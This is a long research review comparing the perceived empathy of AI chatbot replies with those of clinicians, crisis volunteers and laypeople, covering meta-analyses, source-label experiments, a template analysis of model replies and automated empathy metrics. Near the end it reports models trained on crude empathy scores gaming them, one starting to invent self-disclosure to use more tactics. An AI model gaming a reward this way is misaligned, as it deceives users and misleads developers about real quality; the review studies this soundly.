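Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for comparisons published up to November 2024 that used messages from real patients, and found 15. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the humans. Both exceptions were in dermatology. Howcroft and colleagues could pool 13 studies, including one of the exceptions, and all 13 used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

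The studies used different scales, several from 1 to 5 and one from 10 to 50, so averaging the raw gaps would make no sense. Standardised differences put all the gaps in the same unit.

Howcroft and colleagues also express the result as a 73% chance that a chatbot will seem more empathetic than a human practitioner. To see where that comes from, suppose that ratings of AI replies and of human replies both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the AI average is 0.87 higher. Draw one reply of each kind at random and subtract the human's rating from the AI's. On average the result is 0.87. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The AI reply has the higher rating whenever the result is above zero, and zero is 0.87 ÷ 1.41 = 0.62 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution,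 73% of values lie above that point:

P(AI reply scores higher) = Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The same calculation gives 65% and 80% for the two ends of the confidence interval, and 50% if there is no difference. Ratings on a five-point scale aren't normally distributed, and many pairs would tie, so 73% is an approximation. It also doesn't mean that 73% of patients prefer the chatbot.

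The individual studies varied enormously. These are nine of the 13, with the last column worked out from the formula above:

| Questions | Who replied for the humans | Model | Standardised mean difference | Chance that a random AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| AskDocs forum | Volunteer physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
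| German question website | Medical specialists | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Mental health, on social media | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Hospital reception desk | Nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 | 71% |
| Outpatients' messages | The patients' own clinicians and staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
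| Dermatology | The patients' own dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The confidence interval around 0.87 describes uncertainty about the average, so it is much narrower than the range of results a new study might produce. Based on the spread among the nine GPT-4 studies, a tenth study could plausibly find anything from no difference to a difference of about 2.1.

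The studies closest to ordinary care are towards the bottom of the table. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies, which gave results of 0.48 and −0.99. Only the multiple sclerosis study used a validated questionnaire, the CARE measure, on which the chatbot led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. More than 1,100 people with the disease rated the replies, but these covered just four common questions, so the result might not hold for other questions. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that 0.87 is a good estimate of what would happen in a clinic.

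Other reviews also favour AI, but by different amounts. Ong and colleagues pooled 19 effect sizes and got g = 0.54, where g is a standardised mean difference with a small correction for sample size. That corresponds to a 65% chance that a randomly chosen AI reply is rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one, compared with 73% in the review by Howcroft and colleagues. Richter and colleagues got 1.02, but from only four studies, at least three of which Howcroft and colleagues had already included, so their result adds little independent support. The results vary so much that the average depends heavily on which studies a review includes.

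### Weak scales and borrowed judges

Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine of the 15 studies and serious in six. Fourteen used unvalidated measures, mostly single items. One item was "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", so a reply that was merely friendly could score highly. Another was just the word "Empathy". Six studies took their questions from public forums, so the models may have been trained on those threads, although Howcroft and colleagues expect this made little difference.

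None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions. Some were patients with the same illness, and others were laypeople or students. In five studies, including Ayers's, clinicians did all the rating. Ruben and colleagues repeated part of that study with laypeople, using 65 of its 195 questions. They told each of 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient and to rate one reply. The chatbot's replies again scored higher for empathy, by 0.65 points in the direct replication (3.25 against 2.60). That is less than half the gap among Ayers's clinicians, although the replies came from the same collection and both studies used a 1-to-5 scale.

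Another weakness of the usual design is that raters see both replies, and a plain human one may look worse next to a polished one than it would alone. *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?* (Welivita and Pu, 2024) avoided this by using five separate groups of 200 raters, one for the human replies and one for each of four models. The study took 2,000 opening messages, spread across 32 emotions, from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations between paid online participants. Raters judged the human listeners' replies and the models' replies as bad, okay or good. GPT-4 got about 31% more "good" ratings than the humans, LLaMA-2 24% more, Mixtral 21% more and Gemini Pro 10% more. These are relative increases, not percentage points. So the AI advantage doesn't depend on raters seeing the replies side by side.

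Welivita and Pu's comparison was uneven in a different way. They gave the models a definition of empathy, with its cognitive, affective and compassionate parts, and asked for an empathetic reply. The human listeners, who had chatted years earlier, were not given this definition. The raters' tutorial also used it, so they judged replies by criteria that only the models had received. The definition probably raised the models' scores, because in an earlier study by the same researchers GPT-4 scored higher with it than with a basic prompt.

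Some of the human replies were also weak. When someone wrote that their grandmother still sent them food, the human listener answered, "Some habits die hard," and then talked about his own mother. A rater marked this reply as bad, while all four models' replies, which focused on the grandmother's love, received a "good" rating.

### Hurried humans and longer replies

The physicians on AskDocs answer strangers for free in their spare time, so they have little reason to write at length. In a study by Ruben and colleagues, trained students coded 13 features of the physicians' and chatbot's replies on a three-point scale, without knowing that AI was involved. The biggest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with the physicians averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's replies also contained more reassurance and more signs of listening. The comparison therefore partly reflects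 time pressure, which affects physicians but not a chatbot.

Lee and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer to humans by asking a research assistant with training in psychology to answer 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. The instructions were to write, in 100 to 150 words, whatever would best help the person feel better. Raters gave the research assistant's replies an average of 3.41 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.09 for both GPT-4 and Llama 2 and 3.70 for Mistral. Asking GPT-4 for a very high level of empathy barely raised its score, to 4.14, so it was probably already near its ceiling with the ordinary prompt. The study's design removes the time pressure and the competing aim of giving medical information, but one person wrote all the human replies, and someone else might have scored much higher or much lower.

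For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and ten online participants replied to each. A panel of students and research assistants ranked the participants by compassion, and the experiment used replies from only the top five. Those replies averaged 3.50 out of 5 for compassion, and GPT-4's averaged 4.08. In a later experiment, replies from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line averaged 3.47, and GPT-4's again averaged 4.08.

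The phrase "expert humans" in the title may be slightly misleading, though. The volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, where they can hear the person and ask questions, but in the experiments they wrote to invented characters. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online participants. So the experiments show that GPT-4 beats capable people at writing short consoling messages, which is quite different from what crisis workers are expert in.

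The two larger experiments got opposite results on whether the model's advantage was greater for positive or negative experiences. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a greater advantage for bad experiences than for good ones. In Welivita and Pu's data, GPT-4's gain was larger for positive emotions (36%) than for negative ones (27%). The human replies came from very different sources, so either result could reflect the human replies as much as the model's.

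Length is harder to deal with, because a longer reply has more room to restate a problem and offer reassurance. A breast reconstruction study in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested full and brief ChatGPT replies. The chatbot scored higher than the clinicians when the two kinds were combined, but the brief replies alone did not differ significantly from the clinicians' (P = 0.125). The study was small, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage ran from −0.09 to 1.75, so the brief replies may have had an advantage too small for the study to detect.

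Other evidence suggests that length explains only part of the difference. Lee and colleagues note that in Ayers's study, the chatbot's replies still scored higher than the physicians' longest replies. Welivita and Pu told the models to write 28 words on average, to match the human listeners, and all four still did better. Lee and colleagues' own word limit was less effective. Their prompt set a maximum of 150 words, but the replies they measured in a second experiment averaged 219 words for Llama 2 and 186 for GPT-4.

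Whether to correct for length depends on the claim being tested. A hospital deciding which replies to send should compare them at the length patients would receive, since a clinician with 40 messages to answer will keep writing short ones. But testing whether models choose better words than people do requires replies of equal length. The wording of model replies typically follows a fairly fixed pattern.

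### Comparisons without an AI advantage

Nothing about skin disease obviously explains the two dermatology exceptions, which measured different kinds of empathy. The first study measured perceived empathy. Physicians who read the replies blind found dermatologists' replies to their own patients more empathetic than GPT-3.5's. Lay raters leaned the same way, but not significantly (P = 0.09). The second study had no empathy ratings and measured expressed empathy by counting phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chats with human dermatologists and with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that had no instruction to be empathetic. The dermatologists used more of these phrases overall, but the model used more of the compassionate ones.

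Richter and colleagues describe another study that found no clear difference in empathy, in which ChatGPT and gastroenterologists answered questions about inflammatory bowel disease. ChatGPT scored 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and the gastroenterologists scored 3.95. With 1,578 paired evaluations, the study would probably have detected a large difference. Richter and colleagues suggest that these specialists may have written fairly empathetic replies, leaving the chatbot less room to do better.

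An intensive-care study with a newer model points the same way. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, invented three cases of patients near the end of life, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Experienced intensive-care physicians in Sapporo answered them in Japanese, with instructions to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 answered the same questions from a single prompt. Other physicians revised GPT-5 drafts to make a third set. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated all three versions without knowing which was which:

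| Raters | Physician only | GPT-5 only | GPT-5 draft, revised by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses (median empathy, 1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| People outside health care | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The physicians' texts and GPT-5's did not differ significantly in the main analysis. A second statistical model gave GPT-5 a lead of 0.22 points among the lay raters, which is small compared with most earlier results. This time the AI's texts were shorter, with a median of 234 characters against 336 for the physicians'. Taking length into account barely changed the differences, so length does not seem to explain why the AI's usual advantage vanished.

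Kokita and colleagues had only fifteen lay raters, and agreement between raters was low. All raters saw the three versions together, so the revised drafts may have made the other two look equally plain. The researchers also didn't have one physician revise another's draft, so they can't tell whether the revised texts did well because GPT-5 wrote the draft or because someone revised it.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, compares replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. As with earlier models, the physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings for empathy than the AI replies did. Raters disagreed that a reply was empathetic more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

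GPT-5 was therefore ahead of Reddit physicians and about level with physicians who had instructions to be empathetic. This fits the idea that much of the AI advantage depends on which humans researchers choose, but the studies also differed in language, setting and scale, which may explain some or all of the gap. Both models date from 2025, and neither study shows how models released in 2026 would compare.

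### Separating the words from the source

Blinded comparisons measure how raters react to the words alone, but outside an experiment people usually know, or think they know, who is replying. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of this belief, researchers vary the source label, which is what they tell people about the author.

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants each described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), AI-written replies made people feel more heard and better understood than human ones, but people rated a reply lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. With truthful labels, these effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt equally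 heard by either source, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

AI wrote every reply in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025), and only the label varied. People found the replies labeled as human more empathetic. But the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. If a doctor sends AI drafts under her own name, patients who suspect it might therefore find them less empathetic.

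Ruben and colleagues combined both kinds of variation in their experiment with the AskDocs replies. Some participants read a chatbot's reply and others a physician's, and the stated author could be either, whatever the truth. These are the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Who wrote the reply | Stated author: physician | Stated author: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

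The chatbot's replies scored 1.02 points higher than the physicians', averaged over both labels. Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its score by 0.30 points, averaged over both kinds of reply. This increase was about the same for either kind, so the highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants believed a physician had written. With truthful labels, the chatbot's replies still scored higher, at 3.30 compared with 2.58 for the physicians'.

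Exclusions may have biased these figures. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped more than a thousand who failed checks, one of which was to name the stated author correctly. That left 978 participants with the physician label and only 476 with the chatbot label. If people with the chatbot label failed more often, perhaps because they didn't believe it, the ones who remained may not be comparable with those with the physician label. This would affect the estimate for the label more than the much larger estimate for the words.

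Ovsyannikova and colleagues used truthful labels and compared people who saw them with people who didn't. The labels cut GPT-4's lead in compassion by more than half, from 0.65 points to 0.27 against the selected online writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the crisis-line volunteers. In the crisis-line experiment, people who saw the labels still preferred the AI reply 62% of the time.

All of these experiments found that an AI label lowers ratings or shrinks AI's lead. Their results differ on whether AI stays ahead once people know which replies it wrote, and the quality of the human replies may be one reason. A label that lowers ratings by a third of a point still leaves the chatbot ahead if its replies led by a full point, as they did against hurried physicians, but it could easily reverse a smaller lead.

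### Why the label lowers ratings

Part of the reason may be a general distrust of machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Wenger and colleagues point out that people also discount AI advice on dating and moral dilemmas. If this distrust is the main cause, the label should also lower ratings that have nothing to do with empathy. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot label lowered ratings of information quality by about 0.2 points and trust by nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for empathy. But the five ratings moved together so closely that people may have formed one overall impression and based every rating on it.

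A second explanation is that people are reasoning correctly. They believe a machine can't care about them, so they discount its expressions of care. If so, they should mark down replies that claim to share a feeling more than replies that show understanding. The experiment summarised by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard found that pattern, which general distrust of AI would not by itself produce.

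Effort may be a third cause, going by Anat Perry's argument from scarcity, because a chatbot makes no effort to reply. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into the replies. Participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which replies came from AI. They may have been judging how much effort a person would need to write them, or they may not have considered that a model makes no effort.

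Replies that seemed to take more effort still seemed more empathic. In the second of Wenger and colleagues' four studies, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies. Perry seems to be right that effort counts for more in a person, but people didn't see the human replies as especially effortful, which is a problem for her account.

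It is also possible that the label doesn't lower the ratings of AI at all. People may instead rate a reply higher when they think a human wrote it, and an experiment with only two labels can't distinguish the two effects. An unlabelled group helps a little, but its members will guess at the author. Some mixture of these explanations is likely. General distrust may fade as people get used to AI, and earlier studies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite found that good experiences with it reduce aversion. But if people rate AI lower because they believe nobody is there to care, the lower ratings could last as long as that belief does.

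### Choosing the human and rating the machine higher

Wenger and colleagues studied whether people would choose a human or an AI to reply to them, rather than how they rate replies they have already received. In their first study, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between two decks of cards, "HUMAN" and "AI", and got a reply that really came from that source. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and student research assistants wrote the human ones.

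Three more studies changed the participants, the situations or the human writers. In the last one, people described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. They later received replies to one or two of those experiences, written by GPT-4o or a stranger online.

| Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering | Student assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
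| Imagined suffering, student participants | Student assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events | Selected writers and crisis-line volunteers | 62% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own experiences | Strangers online | 58% | 0.26 |

The ratings are for empathy, except in the first study, where they average six items such as feeling comforted and cared for. In every study, people chose the human more often than chance would predict, yet rated the replies higher when they had chosen AI. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The third study used the stronger human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, and AI's lead shrank to 0.18, so the quality of the human writers again made a large difference.

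"Paradox" is a strong word for this, because participants chose a source before seeing any text and rated the text afterwards. Someone can prefer to hear from a person and still think the AI's reply is better written. The preference for humans was also mild, at roughly six choices in ten, and in the first and last studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Some people may have switched decks out of curiosity, since there was no penalty for a wrong choice.

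Even so, the result matters for anyone who uses ratings to predict demand. A clinic might read that patients rate AI replies higher, offer an AI service for emotional support, and find that most of them would rather wait for a nurse. Familiarity with AI might not change that preference. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron says that people who use AI more often were no more willing to choose empathy from it.

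The human option in these studies was always a stranger, which leaves out the main reason people confide in someone. Cameron thinks he might accept less skilful empathy from his best friend because the friend knows him. But sometimes it is harder to confide in someone you know. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a short account of the studies for general readers, describes a hypothetical researcher who boasts to colleagues about a paper that is then rejected. The researcher is embarrassed to face them and doubts that anyone outside the profession would understand, and so turns to ChatGPT.

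Joshua Wenger suggests in the same Penn State interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Someone awake at three in the morning may have to choose between a chatbot's reply and no reply. None of the four studies gave participants that choice.

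## Examining the wording of the replies

Ratings show that people like chatbots' replies but don't show which features of the text they like. To find out, researchers can label what each phrase in a reply does and look for patterns in the labels. Gueorguieva and colleagues did this for replies to people seeking support on Reddit, using ten labels they call tactics. Unlike EPITOME scores, which apply to a whole reply, tactics apply to individual phrases, so they also record the order in which the tactics appear.

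### Coding a reply phrase by phrase

These are the ten tactics, with invented examples addressed to the woman waiting for her biopsy result. The seven tactics that matter later have letter codes.

| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Gives the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation (V) | Treats the feeling as normal or reasonable | "Anyone would be on edge" |
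| Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's strength or worth | "You're handling this well" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You've waited all day for a call" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "One bad moment isn't who you are" |
| Information (I) | Gives a fact or a resource | "Clinics often ring late in the day" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Ring them before they close" |
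| Self-disclosure | Shares the writer's own experience | "I waited nine days for mine" |
| Assistance | Offers the writer's own help | "I'll sit with you while you ring" |
| Questioning | Asks about the person or the problem | "Is anyone with you?" |

Gueorguieva and colleagues drew up a list of tactics from research on empathy and social support, and three coders revised it as they read replies. They dropped a few tactics that rarely appeared, such as prayers and terms of endearment. They grouped the final ten under experience sharing, perspective taking and empathic concern only afterwards, and some fit only loosely. For example, they put empowerment under experience sharing, although a person can pay a compliment without sharing a feeling.

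A coder splits a sentence wherever its function changes and gives each piece one label. When the same label comes twice in a row, it counts once, so a list of five tips is a single instance of advice. Here is a short invented reply to the woman, coded by these rules:

| Phrase | Code |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | X |
| "you're still waiting for your result." | P |
| "It's understandable that" | V |
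| "you're on edge," | P |
| "and you've shown real strength today." | E |
| "You could ring the clinic before it closes," | A |
| "because a nurse can often see whether a result is in." | I |
| "Shouting once doesn't make you a bad mother." | R |
| "Try telling your daughter what you're waiting for." | A |

The reply becomes the sequence XPVPEAIRA. Some of these coding decisions are debatable. The line about being a bad mother could be coded as validation, and another coder might not split "It's understandable that you're on edge". The three coders agreed well on which tactics a sentence contained (0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters). They agreed less on whole sequences. These averaged 10.6 tactics, and turning one coder's sequence into another's took 3.7 changes on average.

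### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the sequences for a pattern that would fit as many model replies as possible. They wrote it as a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search text. The opening of the pattern is:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Square brackets mean "any of these", a question mark means "once or not at all", and a plus sign means "one or more times". A reply may start with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases and validates, in any order and any number of times. It may add one emotional or empowering remark before giving advice, information and more paraphrasing. The full template allows two further rounds, each with some reassurance (V, X, E or R) followed by more advice, information or paraphrasing.

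Two percentages describe how well the template fits. The share of replies matched is the percentage of replies that begin with the pattern. The share covered is the percentage of a matched reply's tactics that the pattern accounts for. In the invented reply, the opening pattern covers XPVPEAI, seven of the nine tactics, or 78%. The full template covers all nine. If the reply had begun with "Is anyone with you?", it would not match, because the template doesn't include questions. The practical reply that tells the woman to ring the clinic wouldn't match either, because it starts with advice.

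A longer pattern is harder to match but covers more of each reply that does match. These are the results for both studies, in per cent:

| Writer | Opening: replies matched | Opening: share covered | Full template: replies matched | Full template: share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 50 | 83 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92 | 58 | 85 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91 | 60 | 90 | 92 |
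| People with psychology degrees | 61 | 47 | 40 | 82 |
| **Second study** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 50 | 69 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 | 88 | 55 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen3 | 62 | 36 | 60 | 81 |
| Reddit users | 12 | 45 | 6 | 90 |

The template therefore matched 83–90% of model replies in the first study, but Gueorguieva and colleagues had built it from those replies, so a good fit was partly guaranteed. The second study is a fairer test because it used 1,000 new posts and newer models, and there the template matched 60–83% of model replies. Only 6% of the Reddit users' replies matched, so the template's 90% coverage of those matched replies does not show that their replies were formulaic overall.

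### People wrote differently, but which people?

The two studies used very different human samples. In the first, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field were paid to write replies and told to write as a close friend and give the best empathetic response they could. In the second, the human reply was the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. The graduates matched the template more than six times as often as the Reddit users, so the human writing varied widely between the studies. Some graduates may also have used AI, since the researchers discarded only the obvious cases.

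Much of the gap with Reddit comes from self-disclosure. Reddit users told a story about themselves in 68% of their comments, compared with 17% for the graduates and none for the models in the first study. The template has no slot for self-disclosure, so a comment with an anecdote near the start can't match it, even if the rest is conventional. It's probably good that models leave this tactic out, because a chatbot that told such a story about itself would be lying.

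Few of the replies contained a question: 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's, 11% of Llama 3.1's and about 1% of Qwen2.5's. A friend would probably want to know whether the woman was alone. The design may have discouraged questions, though, because each model wrote only one reply, which nobody would answer. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked at real conversations with somewhat older models and found questions in 25–34% of the models' turns, compared with 42% for human supporters.

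The prompt told the models to write 100 to 150 words, while the graduates had no length target. GPT-4 Turbo's replies and the graduates' replies both averaged 234 words, so length can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's were so much more uniform. The other two models in the first study averaged 147 and 166 words.

A few features of the method make the template look stricter than it is. Paraphrasing belongs to both the second and the last group in the opening pattern, so a reply that validates and then paraphrases fits the pattern without giving any advice. The rule for splitting "It's understandable that you're on edge" also automatically produces some alternation between validation and paraphrasing. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the coding, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for advice but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. But the same rules applied to the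 human replies, so none of this explains the difference between models and people.

A larger limitation is that each model answered every post from the same prompt, while the human replies came from many different people. One person answering a hundred posts might also follow a template.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people rate model replies so highly because of the template. In the first study, raters gave the models 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy and the graduates 3.71, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. A test would compare replies from the same writer with and without the template, or rearrange the phrases in a reply and see whether its rating changes.

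### Scores computed from the words

Hand coding is slow, so developers often use programs to score replies. The simplest count words from a list. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) applied one of these, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, to replies written for people who had suffered verbal harassment. Model replies averaged 77 for positive emotional tone, compared with 26 for laypeople's replies and 27 for mental health professionals'. The study attributes the models' score to emotional validation, but a word count can't distinguish validation from cheerfulness. The professionals also scored only one point above the laypeople, which suggests that a positive tone isn't a sign of skill.

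Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, tried to do better by measuring several qualities that psychotherapy researchers associate with empathy. The nine systems they tested are now of historical interest, since all were trained on the EmpatheticDialogues conversations and released before ChatGPT. But later researchers have reused the measures, which also show what such scores can and can't detect.

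Specificity is meant to show whether a reply deals with this person's trouble or could go to anyone. It depends on how rare the words are. For a word w that appears in c of the R replies in a collection:

IDF(w) = log(R ÷ c)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) ÷ (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

A reply's specificity is the average NIDF of its words. In a collection of 10,000 replies where the most common word appears in every reply and the rarest in only one, "sorry" would score 0.08 if it appeared in half the replies, and "biopsy" would score 0.75 if it appeared in ten. So a reply that mentions the biopsy scores higher than "I'm sorry to hear that", as it should. But an equally rare word such as "bassoon" would score just as high, because the formula doesn't take the woman's message into account.

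Reflection is how well a reply mirrors what the person has said and felt. PAIR, a small language model built to give trainee counsellors feedback, scores reflection from 0 to 1. Eight of the nine systems scored below the human replies, which didn't score well either. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues caution that PAIR may be less accurate on casual conversation than on counselling.

The measure of word choice compares the emotional strength of the message with that of the reply and treats no difference as ideal, so a calm answer to a frantic message loses points. It also rates each text's strength by its single strongest word, so "you're not a terrible mother" gets the same rating as "you're a terrible mother".

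Diversity was the most useful of the four. The program replaces phrases that recur across a system's replies with placeholders, then counts how many distinct replies are left. Given 5,255 prompts, people produced 5,201 distinct replies and one of the systems produced 795. Ordinary ratings could easily miss this repetition. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues imagine a chatbot that answers every unhappy message with "I'm sorry to hear that" and every happy one with "I'm happy to hear that". If each rater sees only one exchange, the chatbot will seem empathetic, relevant and fluent every time.

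Today's models seldom give everyone the same sentence, but they do repeat the same tactics, which measures of wording or meaning can miss. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. When Zhan and colleagues used it to compare consecutive turns by the same supporter, models and people scored almost the same (0.86 and 0.87), although the models repeated their tactics about twice as often.

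### Training a model to raise the score

A crude score can still be useful for comparing systems whose developers weren't trying to raise it. Once developers train a model to raise the score, the model learns whatever raises it most easily, which may have little to do with empathy. For example, Lee, Suh and colleagues predicted the empathy ratings of replies from the words in them, and the predictions were off by only 0.44 points on a five-point scale. "Really sorry" and a broken-heart emoji were among the strongest predictors, but adding more broken hearts to a reply is unlikely to make it more empathetic.

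*What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* measured specificity, reflection, word choice and diversity in the replies of five modern assistants. The replies scored close to the maximum on three of these measures but lower on reflection. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train for more reflection. The combined score rose, but human raters showed no reliable preference between the old and new replies.

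One explanation is that the reflection score rewards phrasing that readers don't care about. Another is that the original replies already contained as much reflection as readers wanted. It's also possible that readers slightly preferred one version and the comparison was too small to detect it. The study concludes that the measures capture something developers can improve but miss some of what people use to judge replies. A developer who reported only the combined score would have claimed an improvement even though readers showed no reliable preference.

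The number of tactics is no safer as a training target. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues rewarded a small model for using many different tactics in each reply, as well as for quality. The number of tactics per reply rose from 6.6 with the quality reward alone to 8.8, out of a possible ten. Empathy, as scored by an LLM judge, fell from 4.62 to 3.49 out of 5. The model had started talking about itself, probably because self-disclosure was one of the few tactics it wasn't already using.

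### Whether a formula counts against empathy

One reason to think it doesn't is that human professionals also use set techniques. The Association for Psychological Science notes that chatbots' replies resemble the strategies taught in counselling programmes and active-listening workshops, and people don't call counsellors insincere for having learned to paraphrase. A template also leaves the content open. "You're still waiting for your result" and "you didn't get the job" are both paraphrases, and each shows that the writer has taken in a particular message. Someone in distress also usually cares more about whether a reply is good than whether it is original. Gueorguieva and colleagues say they don't mean "templated" as a criticism.

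However, Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a writer who responds to every situation in the same way is by definition ignoring something about each one. Counsellors learn a range of techniques and when to use them. The woman who has to ring a clinic before it closes may need the advice first, and someone whose father has just died may need no advice. There is also a risk to others if people get used to the template and begin to expect it from their friends.

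People also get tired of a formula they see every day. In March 2026 OpenAI changed the tone of ChatGPT's most-used model. According to 9to5Mac, the company had acknowledged that the previous version could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that lines such as "you're not broken" had left some users feeling "infantilized" when they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". A rater who reads a single reply to a stranger can't experience the irritation that comes from repetition.

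The models' template differs from what communication experts teach, which weakens the comparison with counsellors. In the first study, 89–99% of model replies gave advice and very few asked questions. Experts in empathic communication recommend drawing the person out and holding back advice until it's wanted. Many people who post on Reddit do want advice, so the models weren't necessarily wrong to give it. Using a technique doesn't count against a reply, but using the same one for every message makes the reply weaker evidence that the writer has understood the person.

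### Teaching the technique to people

If empathic expression is partly technique, people should be able to learn it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested this in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, with 968 American adults. Each participant had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone with a serious problem, such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. Between conversations, participants got no feedback, two short videos by a communication expert, personal feedback from an AI coach, or both the videos and the coaching.

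An LLM judge used the six Lend an Ear items to score what participants wrote. The score rose when participants encouraged the other person to say more, validated their feelings or showed understanding, and fell when participants gave unsolicited advice, talked about themselves or dismissed the other person's feelings.

| Training | Average gain over no feedback (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
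|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 3% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 22% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26% |

An average gain of nearly one standard deviation is large for a session of about 20 minutes. But only about a quarter of the people who had the coach raised their scores by more than measurement error could explain, as the last column shows.

GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored their replies, using the same principles for coaching and scoring. Participants could therefore have learned what GPT-4o scores highly rather than what makes people feel heard. To check, Kumar and colleagues showed pairs of conversations to 150 other people, who had no training in the principles, and asked which would make someone feel more heard. These observers chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points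 and 93% when they differed by ten. The coach's average effect was 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices gives about 58%. Observers would probably notice a small improvement, but the study did not test the replies on human recipients.

Participants' scores on questionnaires about their own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the empathy they expressed. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge agreed for only 9%. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people may feel for someone but not know how to show it. However, the judge may have been strict, and participants may not have felt much while comforting a program. If the effect is real, wording is poor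 evidence of felt empathy in people as well as in chatbots.

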